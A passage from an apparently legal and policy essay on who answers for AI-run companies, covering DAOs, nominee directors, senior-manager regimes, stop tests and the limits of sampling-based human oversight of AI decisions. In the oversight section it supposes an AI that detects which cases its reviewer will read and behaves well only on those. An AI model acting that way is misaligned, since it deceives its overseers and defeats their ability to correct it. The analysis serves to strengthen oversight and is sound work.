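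LoPucki's prediction that people will certainly launch such companies seems less secure. A founder who withdraws gives up the profits, and most people who use AI to run a business want to keep them. LoPucki suggests other motives, including charity, terrorism, curiosity and escaping liability. No zero-human company seems to have become publicly known since LoPucki wrote, though anyone who set one up for crime would probably hide it.

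The two scholars also disagree about how much difference an ownerless company makes. Bayern argues that software can already do almost everything such a company could, if one human is willing to cooperate. LoPucki answers that the state can imprison that human, and that friends and colleagues can shame them. LoPucki is right that this matters for accountability, but it helps only if the human can stop the software.

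### How far another state can refuse

Under the internal affairs rule, the law of a company's home state governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers, so founders can shop for a state whose management rules suit them. Suppose Ohio enacted House Bill 469, which would ban AI managers, and an AI-run LLC from Delaware opened a shop in Columbus. Ohio could apply its wage, safety and consumer laws to the shop. But the LLC would argue that Delaware law determines who may manage it, and it would have a good chance of winning.

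States have some power to keep such companies out. An out-of-state company normally has to register before doing local business and name an agent to receive lawsuits. Illinois, like many states, has a statute that forbids refusing to register a corporation because its home state's company law is different, but the legislature could repeal it. According to LoPucki, the Constitution lets a state exclude a company from elsewhere unless this interferes with interstate commerce. A local shop is therefore much easier to exclude than a website selling nationwide. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. A rule that treated local and out-of-state AI-run companies alike would probably have a reasonable chance of being upheld too.

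California already applies parts of its corporate law to some companies based mainly there but formed elsewhere. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected that approach in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), so which state's law applies may depend on which court hears the case first. Whatever California decides, only the state where a company was formed can dissolve it.

European countries also have trouble turning away companies incorporated elsewhere. Some traditionally required a company to incorporate where it had its real headquarters, but in the *Centros* case of 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain. LoPucki thinks a treaty probably gives Delaware companies much the same freedom in Germany.

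States have more freedom to regulate what a company does than how it is structured internally. Ohio could require every lender or employer operating there, wherever it was formed, to identify a human with the power to halt its software. Because this would be a condition for lending or hiring in Ohio, the internal affairs rule would be a much weaker defense.

### DAOs, with and without a statute

Decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, are the closest thing to a real test of a company with no human in charge. Software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, governs a DAO along with votes by people who hold its digital tokens. Many DAOs began without registering as any kind of company, which proved risky for the people involved.

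Ooki DAO offered leveraged trading in cryptocurrencies. Its founders had transferred control from their company to token holders in 2021, hoping to put the business beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, announced a $250,000 settlement with the two founders. The Commission treated them as members of an unincorporated association because they had voted with their tokens, and therefore as personally liable for its debts.

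The commission also sued the DAO itself, delivering the papers through the website's help chat and online forum. A federal court in California accepted this method of delivery. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

That judgment was against the DAO, not each voter. But in 2023, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a related case about funds lost to a hacker, another federal judge in California allowed customers to argue that token holders were general partners. General partners have no limited liability, so each could owe the whole loss. Without a registered company, courts tend to hold people liable, sometimes including those who had very little say.

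DAO statutes remove most of that risk. Vermont passed an early one in 2018, allowing an LLC to be governed "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. Wyoming's 2021 statute let software manage a DAO if the software could be updated, but a 2022 amendment gave management to the members, or to the members together with the software. Wyoming also dissolves a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, though an active AI manager would easily avoid that.

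In 2024, Wyoming added a nonprofit form that requires at least 100 members. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the clinic's work on whether an AI could be a Wyoming DAO's managing member or hold its own membership. *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities*, from the Institute for Autonomous Companies, promotes such companies. It reports that the Marshall Islands recognized DAOs in 2022, and it criticizes these laws for not yet covering a company with no human members. Tennessee and Utah have DAO statutes as well as their exclusion laws.

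The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 293* (2026) went further in the version offered in committee on February 4. It would give management of a DAO to its "participants or smart contracts", so programs on the blockchain could manage it alone. According to BillTrack50's *VA HB293* (2026), the bill passed the House and reached a Senate committee that month, and was due to take effect on January 1, 2028.

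Under that version, a DAO would have to report its votes and rule changes every year and keep a registered agent in Virginia, so a victim would know where to send a lawsuit. The agent would not be personally liable for acts done on the DAO's behalf. Participants would normally have limited liability and would not have to be human, because a company is also a "person". The forum post *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* raises the question of what would happen if AI systems held most of a DAO's votes. In Virginia, AI systems could not hold votes in their own names if the law did not count them as persons, but two LLCs that owned each other could hold the votes for them.

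### Software that nobody owns

An AI system might also end up with no owner, for example if records disappear or one agent creates another without instructions. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions and paying its bills after everyone has forgotten who owned it. Fagan worries mainly about tax. A tax-filing service with no traceable owner could avoid tax on its profits, undercut its competitors and gradually replace them.

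Fagan's solution uses old property rules. If someone can trace the AI to its creator, the creator owns it under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a thing also owns what grows out of it. The same doctrine applies if the AI runs on a server that only one person or firm uses. If the AI is untraceable and runs on a large cloud provider's machines, it belongs to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody. If an AI costs more to capture than it is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

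Fagan's rules, which let a finder claim an ownerless AI, would give regulators someone to deal with in future, but victims of past harm are harder to help. If the finder inherits the AI's debts, nobody will want to claim one that has hurt people. If the finder does not, the victims still have nobody to sue. The rules are also hard to apply to Bayern's LLC, because Bayern's third step makes the company the software's owner, even though the company itself has no owner.

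### Reaching the operator or supplier

Even a company with no human in charge depends on somebody's technology. British law recognizes both shadow directors, whose instructions a board usually follows, and de facto directors, who do a director's job without a valid appointment. In *Secretary of State v Deverell* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a shadow director need not control everything or make the board subservient, and that real influence over the company's affairs can be enough.

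A firm that sets an AI manager's goals, monitors its work and overrules it, as Andon Labs does with Luna, could plausibly be a shadow director if a customer's human board signed whatever the AI proposed. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses is much less likely to be one, because it doesn't instruct any particular board. A platform that hosts and updates AI managers falls somewhere in between. If it changed how every client's AI set prices, a court might treat the change as an instruction, though the platform would probably argue that it had only improved a product.

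Operators could also protect themselves by making another company the director. In *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v Holland* (2010), Mr. Holland helped run a company that was the only director of 42 others. The UK Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that he was not a de facto director of the 42, because he had acted only as a director of their corporate director.

Holding someone liable is even harder with Bayern's LLC, because it has no directors for anyone to instruct. Delaware's courts can hear certain claims against anyone who "participates materially in the management" of a Delaware LLC, whatever their title, and that might include an operator. But the operating agreement can remove most of a manager's duties, and under *CML V v. Bax* (2011), an insolvent LLC's creditors cannot sue its managers on the company's behalf. A bankruptcy trustee could still bring any claims the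 company had. British creditors are better placed, because a liquidator can ask a court to make shadow directors contribute to a company's assets if they let it keep trading when they should have known it could not avoid insolvency.

Under a German rule that LoPucki cites, if owners deliberately or through gross negligence let someone who is not allowed to be a director manage their company, they must compensate the company for any damage that person causes by breaching duties owed to it. The rule's term "person" does not literally include software, but a legislature could add it in a few words. That would give the owners of an AI-run company a reason to monitor the software managing it, though the rule could not apply to a company with no owners.

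## Making a named person answer for the organization

Long before AI could run a company, legislators faced companies in which nobody seemed responsible. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators could fine banks but seldom managed to penalize executives, who could say a committee had made the decision. A parliamentary commission called this an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", as Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* (2022) recounts. Britain responded by making a named executive responsible for each part of a financial firm's business. The United States had already required two executives at every listed company to certify its accounts.

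### How the British regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016. By December 2019 it also covered insurers and about 48,000 other firms, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2020). The FCA regulates how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

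A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of risk. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business that person answers for. If the firm then breaks a rule, the manager may have breached the duty of responsibility. The regulator has to prove that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
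2. this person was responsible at the time for managing the activity in question;
3. the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

The regulator can impose an unlimited fine, a public censure or a ban from the industry. A separate offense carries up to seven years in prison for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, but prosecutors do not appear to have used it. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, requiring them to show that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped that rule before it took effect.

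The case closest to an AI-run firm involves TSB, a bank that locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved them to a new computer system in 2018. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on the supplier's assurances that the system was ready without checking them well enough. A manager who relies on an AI supplier's assurances in the same way could be penalized for the same reason.

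### What the regime has achieved

The SMCR has led to few penalties. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports a single enforcement action in that time, the 2018 fine of about £642,430 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to unmask a whistleblower. Figures that the FCA released in 2024 under freedom of information law are only slightly better. Of 30 senior-manager investigations that it had closed since January 2022 and for which it gave an outcome, two ended in a fine or censure, none in a ban, and 28 without formal action.

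The FCA opened 12 such investigations in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the part of 2024 that the figures cover. The law firm Ashurst reports that new cases then picked up. It also found that the 101 FCA investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average. That is a long time to wait for a penalty, especially in a business whose software may change every few months.

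The low number of cases doesn't prove that the regime fails to deter, since a perfect deterrent would produce none. When the PRA surveyed firms for its 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behavior. But this is fairly weak evidence, because firms were describing their own conduct to their own regulator. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) provides slightly better evidence. It reports that several firms told the Treasury that the prospect of personal accountability deters foreign candidates, particularly Americans. Those candidates evidently think the risk is real, although driving away good managers is also a drawback.

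The same consultation shows that much of the regime is paperwork. Firms must certify every year that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs, which at large firms means thousands of assessments. Several respondents called the certificate a formality. Others complained that they had to update statements of responsibilities whenever someone covered for a colleague.

The government plans to remove the certification rules and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute, leaving the regulators to write their own. It would also let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of seeking approval. These plans need legislation, though most of the smaller changes in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) took effect on April 24, 2026. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry about the switch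 to notification. The switch would also matter for AI-run firms, because approval is when a regulator can ask candidates whether they understand the software and can turn it off. The government intends to let regulators still require approval at particular firms.

*FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the FCA proposed changes in June that would let it impose larger fines on individuals, after tribunals had forced it to reduce penalties. In one case, a tribunal upheld Staley's ban but cut his second fine, for misleading the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

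### Signing for the accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executives of both companies claimed not to have known about the frauds. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood.

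A certification made only "to their knowledge" would reward officers for staying uninformed. They must therefore also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that they designed the controls so that important information reaches them, and that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work, so an officer who is never told about problems may have certified controls that do not exist.

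Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was willful.

Convictions have been rare. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the certification rules. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a $2.7 billion fraud, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him. A jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. In 2009 a civil judge, who needed less proof, ordered him to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion.

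Studies of behavior are somewhat more encouraging. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) examined two ways of inflating reported profits. Managers can bend accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or change the business itself, for example by cutting research spending just before the year ends. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, the first became less common and the second more common. Managers seem to have moved from conduct they had to sign for to conduct that was lawful and harder to challenge. The act also created a new regulator for auditors, so the shift can't be attributed to certification alone.

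Certification would be an awkward fit for an AI-run company. The chief executive could ask the AI to evaluate the controls meant to monitor it, then sign the result in good faith. And section 302 covers only companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and a privately owned shop or LLC normally does not file them.

### People who rent out their names

Both regimes assume that the person who signs is an actual executive with a career and some savings to lose. Company law in general does not, and people have sold their services as nominee directors for decades. In the 1990s many of them lived on Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 inhabitants. An English court disqualified one resident, a Mr. Vass, who was a director of more than 1,300 companies and, even working full-time, could have given each only about an hour and a half a year.

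Singapore requires every company to have a director who lives there, and it has a large, open market in nominee directors. Providers advertise the service for about S$2,000 a year. Since 2025, anyone who acts as a nominee as a business must do so through a registered provider, which has to check that the person is fit for the role, and companies must tell the registrar which directors are nominees. But the law defines a nominee as a director who follows the wishes of another person, so a director who did whatever an AI system proposed might not count unless someone could show that the wishes were those of the humans who had configured it.

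Britain has concentrated on checking who directors are. Since November 2025, new company directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House, and existing directors had a year to do the same. The checks should catch invented names and stolen identities, and they make it easier to spot one person holding hundreds of directorships. They would not have stopped Vass, who used his real name.

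Registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, have a similar gap. Britain's register lists anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or significant influence or control by other means. The sole human owner of an AI-run shop could fill in the form truthfully without revealing who sets the prices. If no person met any of the tests, the company would only have to report that.

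The best evidence on how easily people can hide behind companies comes from *Global Shell Games*, a field experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. Posing as business consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for a company whose owner would stay confidential. International standards require such firms to identify the real owner, normally with certified documents. They randomly varied whether the emails suggested a risk of corruption or terrorism, mentioned the rules, or offered extra money to avoid them.

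In 48 percent of their replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any. Firms in classic tax havens followed the standards more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, but a much smaller share asked for certified documents when they were offered more money.

The researchers stopped before buying anything, so some providers might have asked for documents later. Several countries have also tightened their rules since the book came out in 2014. Still, the result shows that average compliance matters less than it seems to, because a buyer needs only one lax provider and an AI agent could send thousands of such emails for almost nothing.

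### What a signature would cost

An owner who runs a profitable business with AI would often take the post themselves, and would probably be a good choice, because they have money at stake and can usually change or replace the software. Finding a suitable person is harder when the owner has to hire someone, either because the owner is another company or because they want to avoid being held responsible.

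A company that hires the cheapest qualified signatory will tend to get the one whom the threat of a fine deters least. If the post carries a 2 percent chance each year of a £500,000 fine, an executive with £2 million in savings faces an expected loss of £10,000 a year and will want at least that much in extra pay. Someone with only £5,000 can't lose more than that, so their expected loss is £100, plus the misery of bankruptcy. Raising the fine to £5 million would put all of the executive's savings at risk and quadruple the extra pay they need, without changing what the poorer candidate needs.

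Insurance has a similar effect for people who do have savings. Delaware lets corporations insure their directors and officers even against liabilities that the company itself could not lawfully cover. The FCA forbids firms to pay an individual's regulatory fine or insure against it, though a policy may still cover legal fees. But an insurer might do some of the regulator's work by refusing to cover a signatory who couldn't show how to stop the AI.

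Prison frightens rich and poor alike, but serious offenses usually require proof of knowledge or intent. A signatory who understands nothing about the business therefore has a decent defense, as Scrushy's acquittal suggests. A ban on being a director means little to someone who never expected to be one, but it would mean much more to an accountant or lawyer who could also lose a license. This is an argument for reserving the post for professionals with a reputation to protect, although they would charge for the risk and a small AI-run business might not be able to afford one.

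Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, recommend "natural-person control" over AI systems in *The Rights Monster*, a working paper from November 2026. Every company would need at least one identifiable human with real control over the business and responsibility for what it does, as summarized by Markovic (2026) in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. The rule would cover companies that operate in a jurisdiction even if they were formed elsewhere. One reason Hoel and Aguirre give is that a company run entirely by AI, which they call an M-corp, has nobody to imprison, so it can treat a fine as a business expense.

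Hoel and Aguirre's proposal improves on a rule that directors must be human, because it requires the named person to have control. But according to Markovic, they admit that they have not found a way to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. This is a large gap, because paid stand-ins are the cheapest way to comply with any rule of this type, and people already sell this service.

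### Blame without control

A stand-in agrees to take the blame, but other people may be blamed for an automated system without having understood that this was their role. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

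One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the plane. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots. Elish argues that automation had worn away the skills they needed, and that the design of the whole system deserved more attention.

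In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This case is less clear-cut than the earlier one because Vasquez had some control: she had been looking at a phone and could have braked. But Uber had chosen to rely on one bored person as the safeguard, and federal investigators criticized its oversight of its drivers.

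Any law on named officers faces a dilemma when the officer has no real control over the AI. Punishing officers who could not have prevented the harm is unfair and does not deter it. But if the law excuses them, as the British test of reasonable steps may do, companies have a reason to appoint officers without control, and then nobody is liable. The law could avoid both problems by making it an offense for an officer to accept or keep the post without the power to stop the AI, and for the owners to appoint such an officer.

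### Tying blame to power

American law can hold executives criminally liable for their companies' food and drug violations. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. An executive can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The president was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg-company executives whose eggs had spread salmonella, without requiring proof that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

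The defense of powerlessness would need to change for AI-run companies, because otherwise every signatory would use it. A legislature could deny it to anyone who helped create the powerlessness, for example by signing a contract that let only the supplier shut the AI down.

Australia's definition of a company officer, which Blycha and colleagues quote, includes people who take part in the company's decisions or have the capacity to affect its financial standing significantly, whatever their title. In 2020 the High Court of Australia held that Michael King, the chief executive of a parent company, was an officer of its subsidiary even though he held no office there. Appointing a stand-in is therefore less useful, because the regulator can also pursue whoever is behind them. The definition still applies only to persons, and a supplier whose software makes the decisions would dispute that it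 was taking part in them.

Another approach is to freeze the company. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes an identity system that would trace who controls each company or AI agent. If the chain of control led to neither a human nor an accountable fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to act for others), the system would treat the entity as dormant. That would deal with two LLCs that own each other, but it would do less about a stand-in, because the chain would still end in a human.

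The most direct test of control is to have the accountable human halt the AI in front of an inspector, without the supplier's help, and keep the essential parts of the business going for a set period. This would show that stopping the AI need not ruin the company. The human would have to pass the test before an AI-run company opened and every few months afterward. A shop, for example, might have to sell goods by hand for a day. Andon Market would have failed this test on the June day when two visitors could not pay because Luna was offline.

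British financial regulators could try this without creating a new kind of office. They can already vary a senior manager's approval, and the government plans to let firms apply for conditional approvals. One condition might be passing a stop test. Regulators could sensibly start with firms that already use AI badly. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has found failings at more than 200 firms.

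A poor signatory could still pass the demonstration and then do nothing all year, so the person also needs something to lose. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a model. It lets the securities regulator recover a chief executive's bonuses and stock profits when misconduct at the company forces it to correct its accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million under section 304, though the regulator never accused him of taking part in the fraud.

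The law could similarly require an AI-run company to pay its accountable human signatory well and hold back most of the money for several years, subject to forfeit. Even a signatory with no savings would then have a substantial sum to lose. A dishonest owner could demand a secret agreement to return the money, but the signatory could break it and keep the money, since courts would probably not enforce it. The expense would be reasonable for a lender but excessive for a gift shop. The arrangement also gives the signatory a strong reason to watch the AI, but not the time or skill to notice when it is going wrong.

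## Whether the responsible person can supervise the AI

Suppose an AI-run lender in Europe decides 50,000 loan applications a day. It has appointed a well-paid officer who has a lot to lose, can switch the AI off and wants to do the job properly. She still has to notice when something goes wrong. Several laws already require such supervision, but they give very little guidance on how many decisions a person has to look at.

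### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or help to hire and fire them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design such a system so that humans can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it in any case and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

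Those abilities come close to effective control, but Article 14 mainly governs how the supplier builds the system. Another article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires these overseers to check any particular share of the decisions, except when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. In that case, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

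Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which take few resources but may pass useless oversight, with experiments on real overseers, which take many and have to fit each setting. A busy regulator will probably choose the checklist, which is also much easier for companies and agencies to satisfy on paper.

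None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. According to the law firm Cooley, the dates were moved because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030.

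Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

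The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having a human sign everything. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay, and argued that the lender who used its score made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A firm that supplies an AI's recommendations could therefore be legally responsible for making the decisions, even if its client employs someone to approve them. European regulators also say in their guidance that a human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

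The AI-run lender would probably say that it needs automation to offer contracts at this scale, and it would then have to provide human review on request. If 1 percent of applicants asked for it, the lender would have 500 reviews a day. Even at three minutes each, which is very little time to consider an objection, these would need more than three full-time staff. The European Commission has proposed a more permissive wording of Article 22, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation after the AI Act's new dates became law in July 2026.

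Under Delaware's *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore its warnings. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the company's directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) because the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended this duty of supervision to officers, who must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upward.

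These duties are much less demanding than Article 14, because a claimant has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. An officer who read a weekly report the AI wrote about itself might well satisfy them. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the board responsible for deciding whether to deploy AI, but acknowledges that directors' duty to act in the company's best interests is rarely enforced.

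### One officer and 50,000 decisions

If the lender's officer spends three minutes on each decision and works eight hours without a break, she can check 160, or 0.32 percent of the total. Checking them all would take 313 people, and the lender would lose most of what it saves by using AI.

Suppose that in one application out of every 1,000 the AI confuses the applicant with someone of the same name. The chance that a random sample of 160 contains at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999^160, or about 15 percent. Over 20 working days she checks 3,200 decisions and the chance rises to about 96 percent. Rarer faults are much harder to find:

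| How often the fault occurs | Faulty decisions by the AI | Chance the officer's sample contains one in a day | In 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 decisions | 50 a day | 15% | 96% |
| Once in 10,000 | 5 a day | 1.6% | 27% |
| Once in 100,000 | 1 every two days | 0.16% | 3% |

The officer catches common faults fairly well, though customers would probably have complained about those anyway. The number of people affected before she sees an example is more troubling. Since she reads 0.32 percent of the decisions, the AI makes on average about 312 faulty ones for each one she reads, however common or rare the fault is. That takes about six working days with the confused names, and two and a half years with a fault that occurs once in 100,000 decisions. A lender can apologize to 312 people and reconsider their loans, but no such remedy is possible if a hospital's AI has prescribed fatal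 doses.

These figures assume that she recognizes every fault she sees. If she recognizes only half of them, the average number of faulty decisions doubles to 625, and her chance of catching the confused names within 20 days falls to about 80 percent. Discrimination is even harder to recognize, because each refusal may look reasonable by itself and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of them.

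Reviewing a larger sample does not help the officer find a disguised fault. If she reads the AI's own summary of each application, an error in the summary makes the wrong decision look right. An AI that could tell which applications she would read could also handle those carefully and the rest badly.

### How well people review AI decisions

Doubts about human review predate today's AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they make faulty systems look acceptable and shift the blame to their operators. He proposed requiring agencies, before using an algorithm, to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, a requirement that Article 14 does not clearly impose.

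Newer experiments mostly support Green. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 on about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. This is directly relevant to Article 14, which covers these kinds of decisions, because companies would appoint similar professionals to supervise the AI.

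Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified job candidates. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants picked white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI was severely biased, they followed its recommendations in up to 90 percent of cases. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were about 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who went against a stereotype, so preparation can help a little.

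Experts trained in using AI can also be misled by its errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for doctors whose recommendations contained no errors. The sample was small and no real patients were involved, but the participants had more relevant training than most company officers have.

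The design of a reviewer's job also affects how many of the AI's errors they catch. In a 2025 experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI's labels on images, Jacob Beck and colleagues found that participants accepted more wrong labels when they had to correct each error they flagged. A company could discourage reviewers from rejecting an AI's decisions, without telling them to approve everything, by requiring a page of explanation for each rejection and only one click for each approval.

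Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 percent on a test afterward and the others 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The experiment covered a single short task and provides little evidence about experienced staff, but it is relevant to AI-run organizations because they will need new supervisors who have learned these skills.

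These studies undermine the assumption that a qualified reviewer will catch an error. They do not show that review is worthless, since the doctors shown planted errors still did reasonably well. Most of the studies also tested people on unfamiliar, artificial tasks.

### What happens when the volume grows

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a company for more than two years and examined 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 AI had written about 90 percent of new changes, and output per developer had roughly doubled.

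The number of changes had tripled, but the company had only one and a half times as many reviewers, so each had twice as much to review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human review also became shallower. The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the typical reviewer approved twice as many changes without writing anything.

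This seems to have done the company little harm. Developers reversed their changes no more often than before, and made no more quick fixes after changes written by AI. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and a bad change might take longer than a few months to cause trouble. The study also covered only one company, which was a keen user of AI.

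The company's target counted finished changes without tracking who was still reading them. This is a legal concern because an officer there could have reported excellent results every month while human supervision declined. Green's remedy would not have detected the decline, because evidence gathered before the AI arrived would have described a review process that later changed.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

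Utah has planned the decline in advance. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, and in October 2026 Nolla Health began using an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describe three stages:

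1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians review and approve every prescription before it goes out.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10 percent, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a human.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the final sample as weekly, but the state and the company say it is monthly. To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

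This is a sensible way to use scarce physicians, because they review most closely when they know least about the system. But the evidence for relaxing their review is weaker than it seems. If none of 500 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 170, at 95 percent confidence. Physicians' agreement with the AI is also a doubtful measure if they see its choice before making their own, because automation bias would raise the agreement rate. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. A better test would have physicians decide before seeing the AI's choice, then compare the two.

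In an earlier pilot, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Common drugs could have made up nearly all of those, leaving rarer ones almost untested, so the state now requires 250 for each group of medications. A third company, Legion Health, needs more than 98 percent agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla's lower threshold may be reasonable, because physicians can legitimately prefer different acne creams.

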